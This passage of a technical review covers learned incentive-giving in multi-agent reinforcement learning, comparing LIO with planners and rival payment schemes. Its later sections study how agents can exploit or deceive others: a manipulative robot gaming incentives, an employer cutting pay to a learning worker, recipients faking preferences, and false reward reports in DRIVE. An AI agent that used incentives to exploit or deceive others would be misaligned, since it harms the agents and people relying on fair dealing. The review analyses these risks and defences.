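Over five runs per setting, agents with homophily learned stable cooperation in Cleanup with three, five and ten agents and in ten-agent Harvest. LIO learned to cooperate in three-agent Cleanup but did worse in larger groups. Without the homophily term, Dong and colleagues' agents did worse than every other method, including selfish learners, in five- and ten-agent Cleanup. The term matters, but these agents choose incentives by ordinary Q-learning, which doesn't credit an incentive for its effect on what recipients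 later learn. Their failure without homophily may come as much from this missing credit as from free-riding.

Dong and colleagues also tested agents using LIO's code and settings, but with the cost coefficient α raised to 0.1, a thousand times its value in LIO's original Cleanup tests. In three-agent Cleanup, these agents did even worse than Dong and colleagues' own agents without homophily. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the wider choice of incentives, since LIO agents can give any amount up to a maximum. But ordinary LIO agents have the same choice and learned to cooperate in three-agent Cleanup, so the higher cost coefficient is a more likely explanation.

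### Would a self-interested agent accept the remedy?

Dong and colleagues say that homophily avoids creating another dilemma, but it does so only because the designers build it into every agent's training. Suppose all ten agents in the public-goods game punish, and the owner of one removes the homophily rule. That agent still contributes but no longer punishes, and it earns about 0.03 more per round if the others each defect 10% of the time. The change cannot leave it worse off, because nobody punishes it.

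An agent that doesn't punish saves less than 2% of its payoff, so its owner might not bother to exempt it. The group can also keep cooperating with five such free-riders, because each remaining punisher would still face four others if it defected, but with a sixth, an agent would do better by defecting. Every owner would therefore like the rule to exist but its own agent to be exempt.

The temptation to free-ride could be larger in Cleanup, since a harvester may reward cleaners at many steps of an episode. The paper does not test a group in which only some agents have the extra term, which would show how much free-riding homophily can withstand. Homophily suits a single developer who trains the whole group, but separate owners would need a way to bind one another, such as a contract that charges every beneficiary.

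### A planner that pays for everyone

A central planner that tries to raise the group's total reward cannot leave the cost of incentives to someone else, and it counts benefits that a self-interested agent ignores. Suppose one lever agent in Escape Room(5, 2) is already in place and the other pulls the lever with probability *q*. In the simplified one-choice version used earlier, a door agent that counts only its own reward of 10 can tolerate an α of up to 10β*q*(1 − *q*)². A planner counts all three door agents' rewards and the lever agent's loss of 1, so its limit is 29β*q*(1 − *q*)².

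With β at 0.0001 and *q* at 0.5, these limits are 0.000125 and about 0.00036. A planner can tolerate nearly three times the cost, but both limits are thousands of times below the full cost, so delay is a much bigger obstacle than free-riding in this game.

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) introduced a planner of this kind two years before LIO. The planner observes the players' actions, gives rewards or fines, and adjusts them by predicting each player's next learning step. Its calculation multiplies the same two factors as LIO's, but it uses the players' total payoff instead of one agent's return and evaluates the second factor at the players' current policies, without a new episode. The planner also has a cost term with a coefficient of 0.0002.

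Baumann and colleagues tested it on three two-player games in which both players get 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. They trained the players for 4,000 episodes, then switched the planner off for another 4,000. The table gives the probability that both players cooperate, averaged over ten runs.

| Game | No planner | With planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
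| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, so the planner only has to get the players there. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player still gains by defecting, and cooperation collapsed once the payments stopped. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in Chicken either. The runs behind the 53.8% figure differed widely, and some pairs were probably still moving toward defection.

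Switching from rewards to fines can reduce payments that have to continue. The players initially cooperate only a quarter of the time, so rewarding cooperation is cheaper than fining defection. Once they nearly always cooperate, fines are cheaper because they are rarely due. By the end of training in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player defected in about 0.65% of rounds. A fine of just over 1 would then cost the two players together about 0.013 per round, whereas rewarding every cooperative act would cost more than 2. A LIO agent cannot make this switch because its network cannot give negative rewards.

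The results also depend on what information the planner has and where the money comes from. In the main tests, the planner was given the players' exact expected payoffs. When it had to estimate them from play, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell to 61.3%, and the average payment per round rose from 0.77 to 3.31.

A version that could only move reward from one player to the other still reached 91.4% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 98.9% in Chicken, but only 69.2% in Stag Hunt. The spread in Stag Hunt is consistent with about seven successes and three failures. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the planner there needs to make mutual defection worse for both players at once, which it cannot do by moving reward between them.

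### From matrix games to Escape Room

In 2021, Yang, Wang and colleagues introduced MetaGrad, a version of LIO with a central planner. It scored about 26 in Escape Room(5, 2) and about 40 in Escape Room(10, 5) after all payments were subtracted, although in training the payments count only through a separate cost term. The incentive function outputs one reward for each possible action, regardless of which agent takes it, so the network's output does not grow with the number of agents. An extended version of Baumann and colleagues' planner did worse in Escape Room because it became numerically unstable.

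Yang, Wang and colleagues compared MetaGrad with planners that are trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and treat each set of payments as an action. Only one of eight runs with these planners succeeded, and it used the same random seed as the search for good settings. These planners fail for the same reason gifting agents do.

The comparison is not quite even, however. The ordinary planner that could choose any amount up to 2 had its payments deducted in full from the reward it learned from, while MetaGrad's cost acted through a separate optimiser with a low learning rate. The ordinary planner therefore learned under strong pressure to stop paying from the start, and it also had no way to attribute the benefits to its payments.

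MetaGrad's scores also count payments as money that leaves the group. If the planner instead taxed the three door agents 0.73 each and gave the proceeds to the two at the lever, the total would be 28 and each door agent would keep 9.27. Door agents left to themselves have no reason to choose this equal split. MetaGrad cannot collect such a tax in Escape Room because its payments there are always positive.

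In a simulated economy where agents gather materials, trade and build houses, a planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and the agents share the revenue equally. The planner tries to maximize total income multiplied by a measure of equality. Over four runs, MetaGrad did better than both the ordinary planner and US federal tax rates. The ordinary planner failed less badly than in Escape Room because agents earn something at any tax rate, so it always has some result to learn from.

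One run shows the danger of looking only one learning step ahead. By episode 1,300, MetaGrad had raised its score by taxing high earners until incomes were nearly equal. The agents then learned that earning more was not worthwhile, and productivity fell to its lowest point near episode 8,900. MetaGrad later lowered the taxes, and productivity recovered.

### When the cheapest scheme is not the best

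Researchers in evolutionary game theory have studied a similar payer, which they call an institution. Their players do not follow gradients but copy others who do better. Much of this work looks for the cheapest way to reach a target level of cooperation. Duong, Durbac and Han (2025), in *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*, give the smallest sufficient increase in a cooperator's payoff as

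*g* + ln(ω/(1 − ω)) / ((*N* − 1)*s*)

where *g* is the average gain from defecting, ω the target share of cooperation in the long run, *N* the population size and *s* how strongly payoffs influence copying. Suppose 100 players can each give a partner 2 at a cost of 1, and *s* is 1. Then *g* is about 1.02. An increase of 1.02 gives 50% cooperation, and 1.07 is enough for 99%.

Reaching the target cheaply may still leave the population worse off. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measures welfare as the players' total payoff minus the institution's spending. Let *a* be the amount a cooperator receives for each unit the institution spends. In the example above, a cooperator adds 1 to total welfare, but the institution wastes 1 − *a* of every unit it spends. If *a* is 0.8, the institution must spend 1.28 per cooperator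 to offset the gain from defecting, which leaves 0.74 of the benefit. If *a* is 0.5, it must spend 2.04 and waste 1.02, slightly more than the cooperation is worth, so even the cheapest scheme that produces mostly cooperation lowers welfare.

The cheapest scheme can also be too small, because spending beyond the minimum raises welfare further if cooperators gain more from a payment than it costs (*a* above 1).

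The zero-sum transfer, with *a* equal to 1, lies between these cases. Nguyen and colleagues prove that welfare then rises to a single peak and falls as the payment grows. Their results also imply that when *a* is 1 or less, the best payment is either zero or close to the amount that offsets the gain from defecting. In the second case, it gets closer to that amount as *s* grows.

These optima are less useful than they appear, because the welfare measure covers only periods when cooperators and defectors coexist and leaves out the time the population spends in full cooperation. In a zero-sum transfer, the payment cancels out of welfare, so the peak reflects how long the mixed periods last. By Duong and colleagues' formula, a payment that exactly offset the gain from defecting would produce cooperation only half the time. The argument about wasteful payments avoids this problem because it holds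 for any number of cooperators.

The same omission affects the comparison of reward with punishment. For 100 players, Nguyen and colleagues' theorem implies that reward yields higher welfare than an equally efficient punishment whenever *a* exceeds about 0.09. But when everyone cooperates, rewards must still be paid while fines cost nothing, as Baumann and colleagues' planner learned.

An institution can also subsidize the enforcers instead of the cooperators. In *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), players can punish defectors or reward cooperators at their own expense. In a large mixed population, punishers earn less than plain cooperators, and the gap equals the cost of punishing times the share of defectors. The gap is the same in the ten-agent game. A subsidy larger than this gap removes the advantage of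 leaving the punishing to others. In the ten-agent game, 0.32 per round would always be enough.

The same paper simulated 10,000 players on a grid, each playing only its four neighbours. Subsidising punishers, or both kinds of enforcer, raised cooperation, but subsidising plain cooperators did little or made things worse. The subsidies worked only when punishments were strong. When each act of enforcement cost 0.6, subsidies helped if enforcers changed a neighbour's payoff by 3, but cooperation nearly vanished under every subsidy if they changed it by 1 or less. Defectors survived in every case.

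### When planner and agents learn together

A planner that adjusts its payments while the agents are still learning may chase a moving target. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, study a rule that avoids predicting the agents' learning. The planner moves each player's price per unit of action towards that player's externality, the effect of the action on everyone else. In symbols, the target price is

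*p*ᵢ = ∂Φ/∂*x*ᵢ − ∂ℓᵢ/∂*x*ᵢ

where *x*ᵢ is the player's action, ℓᵢ its own cost and Φ the cost to society.

If the process settles, it settles at the best outcome. At an equilibrium where no player is at the limit of its range, each has ∂ℓᵢ/∂*x*ᵢ + *p*ᵢ = 0. Substituting the target price gives ∂Φ/∂*x*ᵢ = 0 for every player. If Φ is strictly convex, only its minimum satisfies these equations.

The process converges if prices change much more slowly than the players' strategies and the game meets further conditions. Maheshwari and colleagues also assume that each set of prices leads to exactly one equilibrium. For road tolls, they prove convergence only from starting points near the best tolls. Planners that adjust prices by following a gradient, as MetaGrad does, are guaranteed to reach the best outcome only under stronger assumptions. The paper gives a two-road example where those assumptions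 fail.

Externality prices are also not the smallest payments that would work. In this report's Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating raises the other player's payoff by 2, so the rule would pay 2 for cooperation, although anything above 1 is enough. The social cost in these theorems does not include the payments.

*A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* does include them. The agents' costs are unknown at first, so the planner alternates between random payments, which reveal them, and the payments that are best under its current estimate. After *t* rounds, the squared error of the estimate shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*t*, up to a constant. The sum of the squared gaps between the actual and lowest possible social cost grows no faster than √*t* · log *t*, so the average gap goes to zero.

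That proof assumes that agents reach the new equilibrium immediately after every change in payments, which removes the delay that causes LIO's trouble with costs. Maheshwari and colleagues allow agents to learn gradually but require the planner to wait for them. LIO and MetaGrad instead change the payments after every learning step, while the agents' policies are still far from settled.

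## How has Learning to Incentivize Others fared in later tests?

Most later results for LIO come from researchers who ran it as a baseline for their own methods. In those tests, it usually did better than selfish learning in groups of two but worse than the new method. In larger groups, it often did little better than selfish learning, and once did much worse. The main competing methods all set payments without predicting how recipients will learn, so they avoid LIO's trouble with delayed benefits but cannot calculate which payments are worth making.

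### How the rivals set their payments

Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange*, introduced a method called MATE. Its payments are tokens of a fixed size, normally 1, which agents exchange in a kind of handshake:

1. An agent checks whether its latest reward and its new prospects are together at least as good as it had expected. If so, it thanks every neighbour with a token.
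2. Each neighbour adds the token to its own latest reward and makes the same check. If the result is good enough, it sends a token back. If not, it sends a penalty of the same size.
3. The first agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, so one dissatisfied neighbour is enough to penalise it. Agents that received thanks add one token, however many neighbours thanked them.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators each get a token and a positive reply, which raises their payoffs from −1 to 1. A lone defector sends its partner a token, but the token doesn't make up for being exploited, so the partner replies with a penalty, leaving the defector with −1 and the cooperator with −2. Cooperating is now better by 2 against a cooperator and equally good against a defector. With a token smaller than 1, defecting would still be better against a defector.

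MATE uses only an agent's own rewards and its neighbours' messages, which is far less information than LIO needs. But an agent sends a token as thanks to all its neighbours, including those that did nothing to help, and someone has to choose the token's size.

Altmann, Winter and colleagues (2024), in *MEDIATE*, let the agents work out the token themselves. Each starts at 0.1 and adjusts its token after every ten episodes by

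0.1 × (relative change in the agent's average estimate of future reward) × (size of the lowest reward it has received)

MEDIATE's token cannot fall below zero. The agents then average their tokens through a protocol that hides each agent's value, because cooperation was highest when both agents used the same suitable value. The token follows the agents' expected reward, whether or not the payments change anyone's behaviour.

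In LASE, the empathy-based method, an agent gives each other agent a share of its latest reward based on how helpful it estimates that agent has been. With *N* agents, each recipient can get at most 1/(*N* − 1) of that reward, and an agent that has just earned nothing can't give anything. In Cleanup, a harvester can therefore reward a cleaner only when the harvester picks an apple.

In DRIVE, an agent doing at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward so far minus that figure. The first agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it sent. For example, if a defector has just earned 0 and its partner averages −3, the reply is −3 and the two swap payoffs. No agent has to learn or choose a payment, but all must disclose their rewards, and the formula transfers the difference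 whether it came from exploitation or skill.

The methods also differ in what a payment costs the agent that makes it:

| Method | Size of payment | Cost to the giver |
|---|---|---|
| LIO | Learned, up to a set maximum | α times the payment, counted only by the incentive function |
| MATE | Fixed token | None |
| MEDIATE | Token agreed by the agents | None |
| LASE | Share of the giver's reward | Full amount |
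| DRIVE | Difference between rewards | Full amount with two agents |
| Zero-sum gifting | Fixed gift | Full amount |

DRIVE can create reward when there are more than two agents. Suppose one agent earns 1 and two neighbours, each averaging 0, both reply with −1. The first agent loses 1 and each neighbour gains 1, so total reward rises by 1.

LASE provides some evidence that an agent can gain by giving rewards to others, even when the full amount comes out of its own reward. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, one LASE agent played four-agent Cleanup with three selfish learners. Its gifts led one of them to clean, while the LASE agent and the other two picked apples. Groups of four selfish learners earned almost nothing in this game, so the LASE agent was better off even after subtracting its gifts. The two selfish learners that picked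 apples also gained, without giving anything away.

### Scores in the Coin game, Harvest and Cleanup

Phan and colleagues ran LIO 20 times in each version of the Coin game and Harvest. In the Coin game, with two or four agents, it earned the second-highest total, behind MATE. With two agents, one LIO agent appeared to collect most of the coins and reward the other for keeping away.

In six-agent Harvest, LIO, MATE, gifting and selfish learning did about equally well. With 12 agents, LIO learned more slowly than gifting and selfish learning, then overtook them, but its performance later declined as agents tagged one another more. MATE did best and did not decline.

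MATE's lead depended on the size of its token. Phan and colleagues tried tokens of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 in the four-agent Coin game. MATE earned more than LIO only with a token of 1, and with any other size it earned less than random play. In Harvest, any token from 0.5 to 2 worked well, but MATE did worse than LIO with a token of 0.25. With a token of 4, agents near each other gained more by standing idle and exchanging tokens than by collecting apples. This could happen only because sending a token did not reduce the sender's own reward.

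The papers on MEDIATE and LASE give numerical scores for LIO. The table shows the group's total reward for each game except the Coin game, where it shows the share of collected coins that matched the collector's colour.

| Game | LIO | Selfish learners | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game, two agents, rewards divided by ten | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.97 (MEDIATE) |
| Coin game, six agents | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.50 (MEDIATE) |
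| Harvest | 1,192 | 1,220 | 1,232 (MEDIATE) |
| Cleanup, eight agents | 1.3 | 0.1 | 56.5 (LASE) |
| Snowdrift, eight agents | 20.3 | 135.0 | 232.6 (LASE) |

The first three rows are averages over eight runs and show the better of MEDIATE's two versions in each game. The LASE paper uses five runs in its main tests but gives no margin of error for the eight-agent scores.

At normal rewards, a matching coin adds 1 to the group's total and any other coin lowers it by 1. With six agents, LIO's share of matching coins is 0.17, which is what agents would get by picking up coins of any colour. At that share, each coin lowers the total by about 0.66 on average. MEDIATE's share of 0.50 is much better, but it only keeps the total from falling on average.

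LIO and selfish learners scored too close together in Harvest to tell which did better, given margins of error of 20 for LIO and 25 for selfish learners. Zero-sum gifting scored 1,230 in the same test, so there was little for any payment scheme to improve.

LIO's worst result is in Snowdrift, where clearing a snowdrift gives every agent a reward of 6 but takes 4 from the agent that clears it. An agent therefore gains 2 by clearing a drift even if no other agent rewards it for doing so. If these rewards stayed the same in the eight-agent version, each cleared drift added 44 to the group's total reward. On average, selfish learners cleared about three of the 12 drifts per episode, LASE agents about five, and LIO agents fewer than one.

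LIO agents that gave no incentives would learn just as selfish agents do. The LIO agents scored much lower than selfish agents, which suggests that giving incentives drew them away from a profitable action or that LIO's settings were poor. The paper does not list those settings, so it is hard to tell which.

Dong and colleagues also found that LIO did worse in larger groups in Cleanup. This fits the concern of LIO's original reviewer that the method's estimates would become less reliable as more agents learned at once, but none of these tests isolates that cause.

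### When the rewards change scale

Altmann and colleagues tested whether payment methods keep working when the size of the rewards changes. LIO agents cooperated at a high rate with the original Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, but they cooperated less when every payoff was multiplied by the same number, which left the dilemma itself unchanged. DRIVE agents cooperated in both versions.

They then changed the scale during training, which lasted 4,000 epochs of ten episodes each. They used four patterns:

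- **Steady growth,** from the original size to five times as large.
- **Steady decay,** to about 2% of the original size.
- **Steps,** starting at ten times the original size and rising further every 1,000 epochs.
- **A shrinking wave,** which repeatedly brought rewards close to zero and back up.

Across 20 runs per test, LIO's cooperation fell significantly in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two-agent Coin game and 12-agent Harvest. LIO was especially sensitive to the wave pattern. DRIVE coped with the first three patterns and recovered quickly from dips during the wave.

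LIO's maximum payment explains part of the problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the temptation to defect is 1 at the original payoffs and grows in proportion to them, but Altmann and colleagues kept LIO's maximum at 3. Once payoffs are more than three times their original size, no payment is large enough on its own to make cooperation worthwhile. Payoffs that grow steadily pass that point halfway through training, and payoffs that grow in steps are past it from the first step. Agents that remember the last round could still cooperate by reciprocating.

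Shrinking rewards to 2% of their original size causes a different problem. The temptation to defect is then only about 0.02, but payments can still be as high as 3, so an incentive function that pays even slightly too much for defecting can outweigh the game's own payoffs. The cost coefficient α also becomes more harmful, because smaller payoffs lower its highest workable value.

The incentive function also changes only in small steps. During the wave, the payment needed falls almost to zero and rises again about every 1,600 epochs, so the function may still be adjusting to one scale when the next arrives.

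Altmann and colleagues also rescaled each agent's returns to a standard size before every update, which keeps changes of scale from affecting selfish learners. This cannot solve the problem for LIO, because a recipient's returns already include the payments, and rescaling the sum doesn't change the size of a payment of 3 relative to a temptation of 10. Scaling the maximum payment with the rewards might help, but Altmann and colleagues did not try this.

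None of the four patterns affected LIO in the four-agent Coin game, perhaps because its agents cooperated little to begin with. In Phan and colleagues' tests of the same game, only 30% to 40% of the coins that LIO agents collected were their own colour, compared with the 25% expected if they collected coins indiscriminately.

MATE was more fragile than LIO. Its usual token of 1 is the smallest that works in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so any increase in the payoffs makes it too small. In some tests with changing rewards, MATE did worse than selfish learning.

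In MEDIATE's test with rewards divided by ten, MATE and LIO both scored 0.69. This result supports the same concern about fixed payments, but it is weaker evidence about LIO because the paper gives no LIO score for the two-agent game at normal rewards.

### What DRIVE proves

Altmann and colleagues prove that DRIVE makes cooperation the better choice in any two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever the other player does. The result still holds if all payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount. The proof covers only the incentives agents face, and the researchers state that it does not guarantee that learning will converge to cooperation.

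For larger games, they prove that such changes do not alter the agents' learning updates if returns are rescaled to a standard size. Agents therefore learn to cooperate or defect as they would have without the changes. The evidence that DRIVE produces cooperation in Harvest and the Coin game comes from experiments.

The proof for the Prisoner's Dilemma also assumes that a lone defector's partner has an average reward of −3, as if it had been exploited in every round. But if the first defection follows many rounds of cooperation, the partner's average is still close to −1, so the defector's reward changes from 0 to about −1, which is what it would have received for cooperating. Any real penalty has to come later, as a result of the defection lowering the partner's average and raising the defector's own.

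A defector can also escape the penalty by never reporting its reward. It then keeps its 0 and its partner keeps −3. LIO does not need this report from the recipient, but its incentiviser has to observe far more.

### How much weight can the comparisons bear?

Researchers have more reason to tune their own method than an older one they compare it with. Phan and colleagues partly guarded against this by choosing the shared settings, such as network size, for LIO and selfish learning, and then using them for MATE. But they list no search over LIO's maximum payment or its cost coefficient, α. They set α to 0.001 in every game, although Yang and colleagues had described it as sensitive.

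The maximum reward agents could give each other may have affected LIO's results in Harvest, where a LIO agent could give each recipient at most 0.25, a quarter of an apple. MATE's token was four times as large, and MATE lost its lead over LIO when its token was also 0.25. The two limits are not fully equivalent, because a LIO recipient adds up the rewards from everyone, whereas MATE counts at most one token of thanks and one reply.

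The results are also less independent than one might assume from the number of papers. The papers on MATE, MEDIATE and DRIVE come largely from one group at LMU Munich and use the same maximum payments for LIO, so a weakness in that group's version of LIO could affect all three. A later test of MATE with quantum learners, by Kölle and colleagues, shares an author with this work, since Kölle also co-wrote the 2024 papers on MATE and MEDIATE. LASE comes from a separate group in Beijing, which had not released its code when the paper appeared.

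None of these papers set out to reproduce Yang and colleagues' results, and none used Escape Room, where LIO did best. The LASE paper used Cleanup, but with more agents, a limited view of the map and no cleaning beam. Altmann and colleagues came closest to a replication when they tested LIO at the original Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. They set α to 0.001 instead of the original 0, and LIO cooperated. Both papers on MATE copied LIO's Prisoner's Dilemma curve from Yang and colleagues, so it adds no new evidence.

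The methods differ in how much of each payment they charge to the agent that makes it, and this affects how much each comparison shows. LIO and MATE are on nearly equal terms, since LIO charges a thousandth of each payment and MATE charges nothing. LIO's lead over zero-sum gifting is less informative because gifting agents are charged the full amount. LASE agents are also charged in full, which makes their lead over LIO more impressive, but without LIO's settings it is hard to know how strong a version of LIO they beat.

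All these tests used small neural networks that learned from scratch, not language models. ShapeLLM used language models as players, but they could not give one another rewards.

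## Can incentives be used to exploit other agents?

An incentive function serves the agent that owns it, and LIO's training objective for the function contains no term for the recipient's welfare. The recipient benefits only if the incentiviser can't get what it wants without making the recipient better off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a LIO agent whose partner could not reward it learned to defect while rewarding the partner for cooperating.

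Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from "misusing the incentive function to exploit others". They suggest drawing on research into reward tampering, in which agents interfere with the process that produces their rewards.

A LIO recipient has no way to recognise a bad deal and refuse it. Its learning rule receives one number at each step, the sum of its extrinsic reward and its incentives, so an incentive of 2 has the same effect as picking two apples. Any positive incentive raises that number, so a learner that maximises it has no reason to refuse one. To detect exploitation, the recipient would have to record incentives separately and compare its outcome with some other standard, such as the reward it would have received without them.

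### How a recipient can end up worse off

An incentiviser gains whenever the behaviour it induces is worth more to it than the rewards it gives. The recipient can lose from the same exchange if those rewards have no value outside training. An agent that gives up ten apples for rewards totalling 11 gains by its own measure, but its owner may have lost ten apples and received nothing.

The recipient can also lose if its behaviour outlasts the payments. Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, show how an employer could use this deliberately. In their example, a worker chooses between three levels of effort, and each success is worth 1 to the employer, who pays only for success:

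| Effort | Cost to the worker | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Some | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Full | 1/2 | 1 |

With a fixed rate of pay, the employer can make at most 1/3 per round. It can make more if the worker is a "mean-based" learner, which favours the action with the best total payoff so far. The employer pays slightly more than 2/3 per success for the first half of the game and nothing for the second half. At first the worker makes a full effort and earns about 1/6 per round. When the pay stops, it drops from full effort to some effort and loses 1/6 per round. It keeps making some effort because that action's total payoff still includes the well-paid early rounds and takes the rest of the game to fall to zero. The employer averages 5/12 per round, a quarter more than under the best fixed rate, and the worker ends with almost nothing.

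Guruganesh and colleagues prove that when projects can only succeed or fail, the employer's best plan against such a learner is to pay a fixed rate and then stop paying. In some of these games, the worker also does better than under the best fixed rate. The employer gains nothing from changing the rate if the worker has no "swap regret", meaning that it could not have done noticeably better by replacing every use of one action with another. The employer also needs to know when the game will end, and its possible advantage shrinks as the end time becomes less certain.

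LIO looks only one update ahead, so it cannot plan such a scheme. But its cost term can produce the same pattern by shrinking payments once the recipient cooperates. In the earlier worked example, the recipient was cooperating 90% of the time when payments stopped, and its cooperation rate took about 2,700 episodes to fall to 50%. In that time, it would cooperate about 10,400 times without pay, each time giving up 1 and earning the incentiviser 2.

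Promises can hurt recipients even when nothing is paid. *Manipulation in Games*, by Eidenbenz, Oswald and colleagues, gives the example of two prisoners who can each stay silent, testify against the other, or confess. The table shows how many years one prisoner saves compared with a four-year sentence. The numbers after the plus signs are extra rewards that a police chief promises.

| | Other stays silent | Other testifies | Other confesses |
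|---|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Testify** | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **Confess** | 0 + 5 | 0 + 2 | 0 |

Without the promises, both prisoners testify and save one year each. With the promises, each prisoner does better by confessing if the other stays silent or testifies, and no worse if the other confesses. So both confess and save nothing, and the chief owes them nothing. *Game Manipulators* (2023) describes how outsiders could use binding offers to extract fees from players and leave them in a worse equilibrium.

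LIO recipients do not respond to promises, but manipulating learners may still cost little. *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* considers a designer that changes the players' payoffs before each round. The designer wants the players to choose its target actions in nearly every round, at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The average cost per round would then shrink towards zero, whether the designer meant to help or harm the players.

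### PIMbot: one manipulative robot

*PIMbot* (Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests what one manipulative robot can do to a group that uses LIO. Simulated wheeled robots play Escape Room and the Prisoner's Dilemma, with ten runs per environment.

In one test, the manipulator kept giving the others incentives but ignored any it received. It consistently earned more than they did. The group also reached the highest total reward sooner, after 12,500 episodes instead of 20,000 with two robots, and 10,500 instead of 14,000 with four. This is probably because the others could not use incentives to get the manipulator to go to the lever, so the group settled its roles earlier. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the manipulator reached its highest payoff, but the pair did not reach the highest total.

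In another test, the manipulator sent the others a constant payment much larger than any reward in the game. The group's success rate in Escape Room dropped sharply after the early exploration. Nikkhoo and colleagues attribute this to the payment swamping all other rewards, so that the robots stopped learning. A simpler explanation may be that the robots earned more by staying in the room. In Yang and colleagues' version of the game, an episode ends when an agent leaves by the door, which would also end the payments. This explanation depends on the robots' version working the same way.

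The manipulator could also do damage through its own actions, by staying put or trying to lower its own reward. The success rate fell to zero when the task needed every robot, but the group still succeeded when it had a robot to spare. This is sabotage more than misuse of incentives, since any task that needs every robot fails if one won't take part.

Nikkhoo and colleagues programmed the manipulations by hand, so their tests show that LIO agents are vulnerable, but not that a self-interested agent would learn to attack them. They also do not describe any charge for the flood of payments. They suggest but did not test three possible defences: exploration that does not depend on incentives, a central unit to manage payments, and tasks that rely on fewer robots.

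### Is it deception?

Chelărescu's review of letting agents reshape each other's rewards considers deception the main risk. An agent deceives others by hiding its intentions or by convincing them that a poor strategy is in their interest. In one scenario, set in Harvest, an agent with unlimited gifts rewards the others for exploring less of the orchard and keeps most of the apples for itself.

The review contains no experiments of its own, but there is a similar case in Phan and colleagues' tests, where the LIO agent appeared to reward its partner for staying away from the coins.

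"Deception" may be the wrong word for this, because the payments are real and the incentiviser makes no false claim. It doesn't need to lie to a recipient that accepts every payment, so methods for catching liars might miss the problem. Chelărescu's review discusses tempting an agent to see whether it misbehaves, which it calls unethical, and judging an agent from what it says over a communication channel. Neither would reveal much about an agent that has learned to pay others to stay away because doing so is profitable.

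Chelărescu is also concerned about central planners whose payments agents cannot refuse. If agents could choose between competing planners, the planners might compete by deceiving them.

### When recipients manipulate the payer

A payer that tailors its incentives to each recipient gives recipients a reason to seem harder to persuade than they are. In *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026) study a regulator that subsidises sustainable choices, such as cycling, and offers more to people who are less inclined to make them. A keen cyclist might therefore pretend to prefer driving to get a larger subsidy.

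Earlier research usually assumed that the payer believed a false profile at once. In Araldo and colleagues' model, the regulator infers the profile from past choices, so the cyclist has to keep making choices that it does not like. The gain from this imitation in round *t* is at most

*R* · √((*t* − 1)*D*/2)

where *R* is the difference in the agent's expected utility between the highest and lowest subsidies, and *D* measures how easily the regulator can tell the two profiles apart from a single choice. Manipulation cannot pay while this limit is below the cost of making the unwanted choices. A regulator that struggles to distinguish the profiles is therefore harder to manipulate, although its subsidies are also less accurate. The limit loosens with time, as the regulator collects more misleading evidence.

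In simulations based on travel choices in London, with subsidies of up to £0.90, the agent lost more from imitation than it gained. It gained overall only when the regulator believed the false profile immediately. But the agent in this model has to choose one profile and stick to it. An agent that could plan ahead and change its behaviour once the subsidy rose might do better.

Ordinary LIO recipients do not plan ahead, but a recipient trained to shape the incentiviser's behaviour might withhold cooperation to get larger payments. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers the recipient's reward by 1 and raises the incentiviser's by 2. A recipient that rarely cooperated for less than 1.9 could take most of the joint gain. A LIO incentiviser with a very low cost coefficient α might pay its maximum of 3, which would leave it 1 worse off if the payment were counted in full. A low α keeps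 payments from vanishing too early, but it could also make the incentiviser easier to exploit.

Methods that rely on reported rewards have a similar weakness. In DRIVE, an agent that falsely replies with a difference of −10 takes 10 from the other agent's reward and adds 10 to its own. The other agent counts only the lowest reply, so a single false reply is enough to cause this. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could undermine cooperation and leave protection against them to future work.

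### Which defences have been tested?

Yang and colleagues suggest that a more intelligent recipient could accept only some incentives, depending on how the giver behaves. Chelărescu similarly proposes rejecting incentives from agents with a bad reputation. Neither tested the idea, and nobody appears to have tested it with LIO since. Reputation can also be unreliable, because an agent can cooperate until others trust it and then exploit them. The review raises this problem in the context of choosing partners.

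The manipulative robot in effect refused every payment by ignoring incentives, and this worked well for it. But if every agent did the same, payments would change nothing, and LIO agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma would have no more reason to cooperate than selfish learners. Refusal has to be selective, as it is with contracts that agents can judge as a whole before play begins.

A recipient could instead discount payments by counting only a fraction *w* of each. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it would then need a payment of more than 1/*w* to cooperate. This would get it a larger payment, but at *w* = 1/2 the threshold reaches 2, which is all that its cooperation is worth to the incentiviser. If the recipient discounted more heavily, the incentiviser would lose by paying enough, and they would miss a deal that could have helped both. Discounting also appears to be untested.

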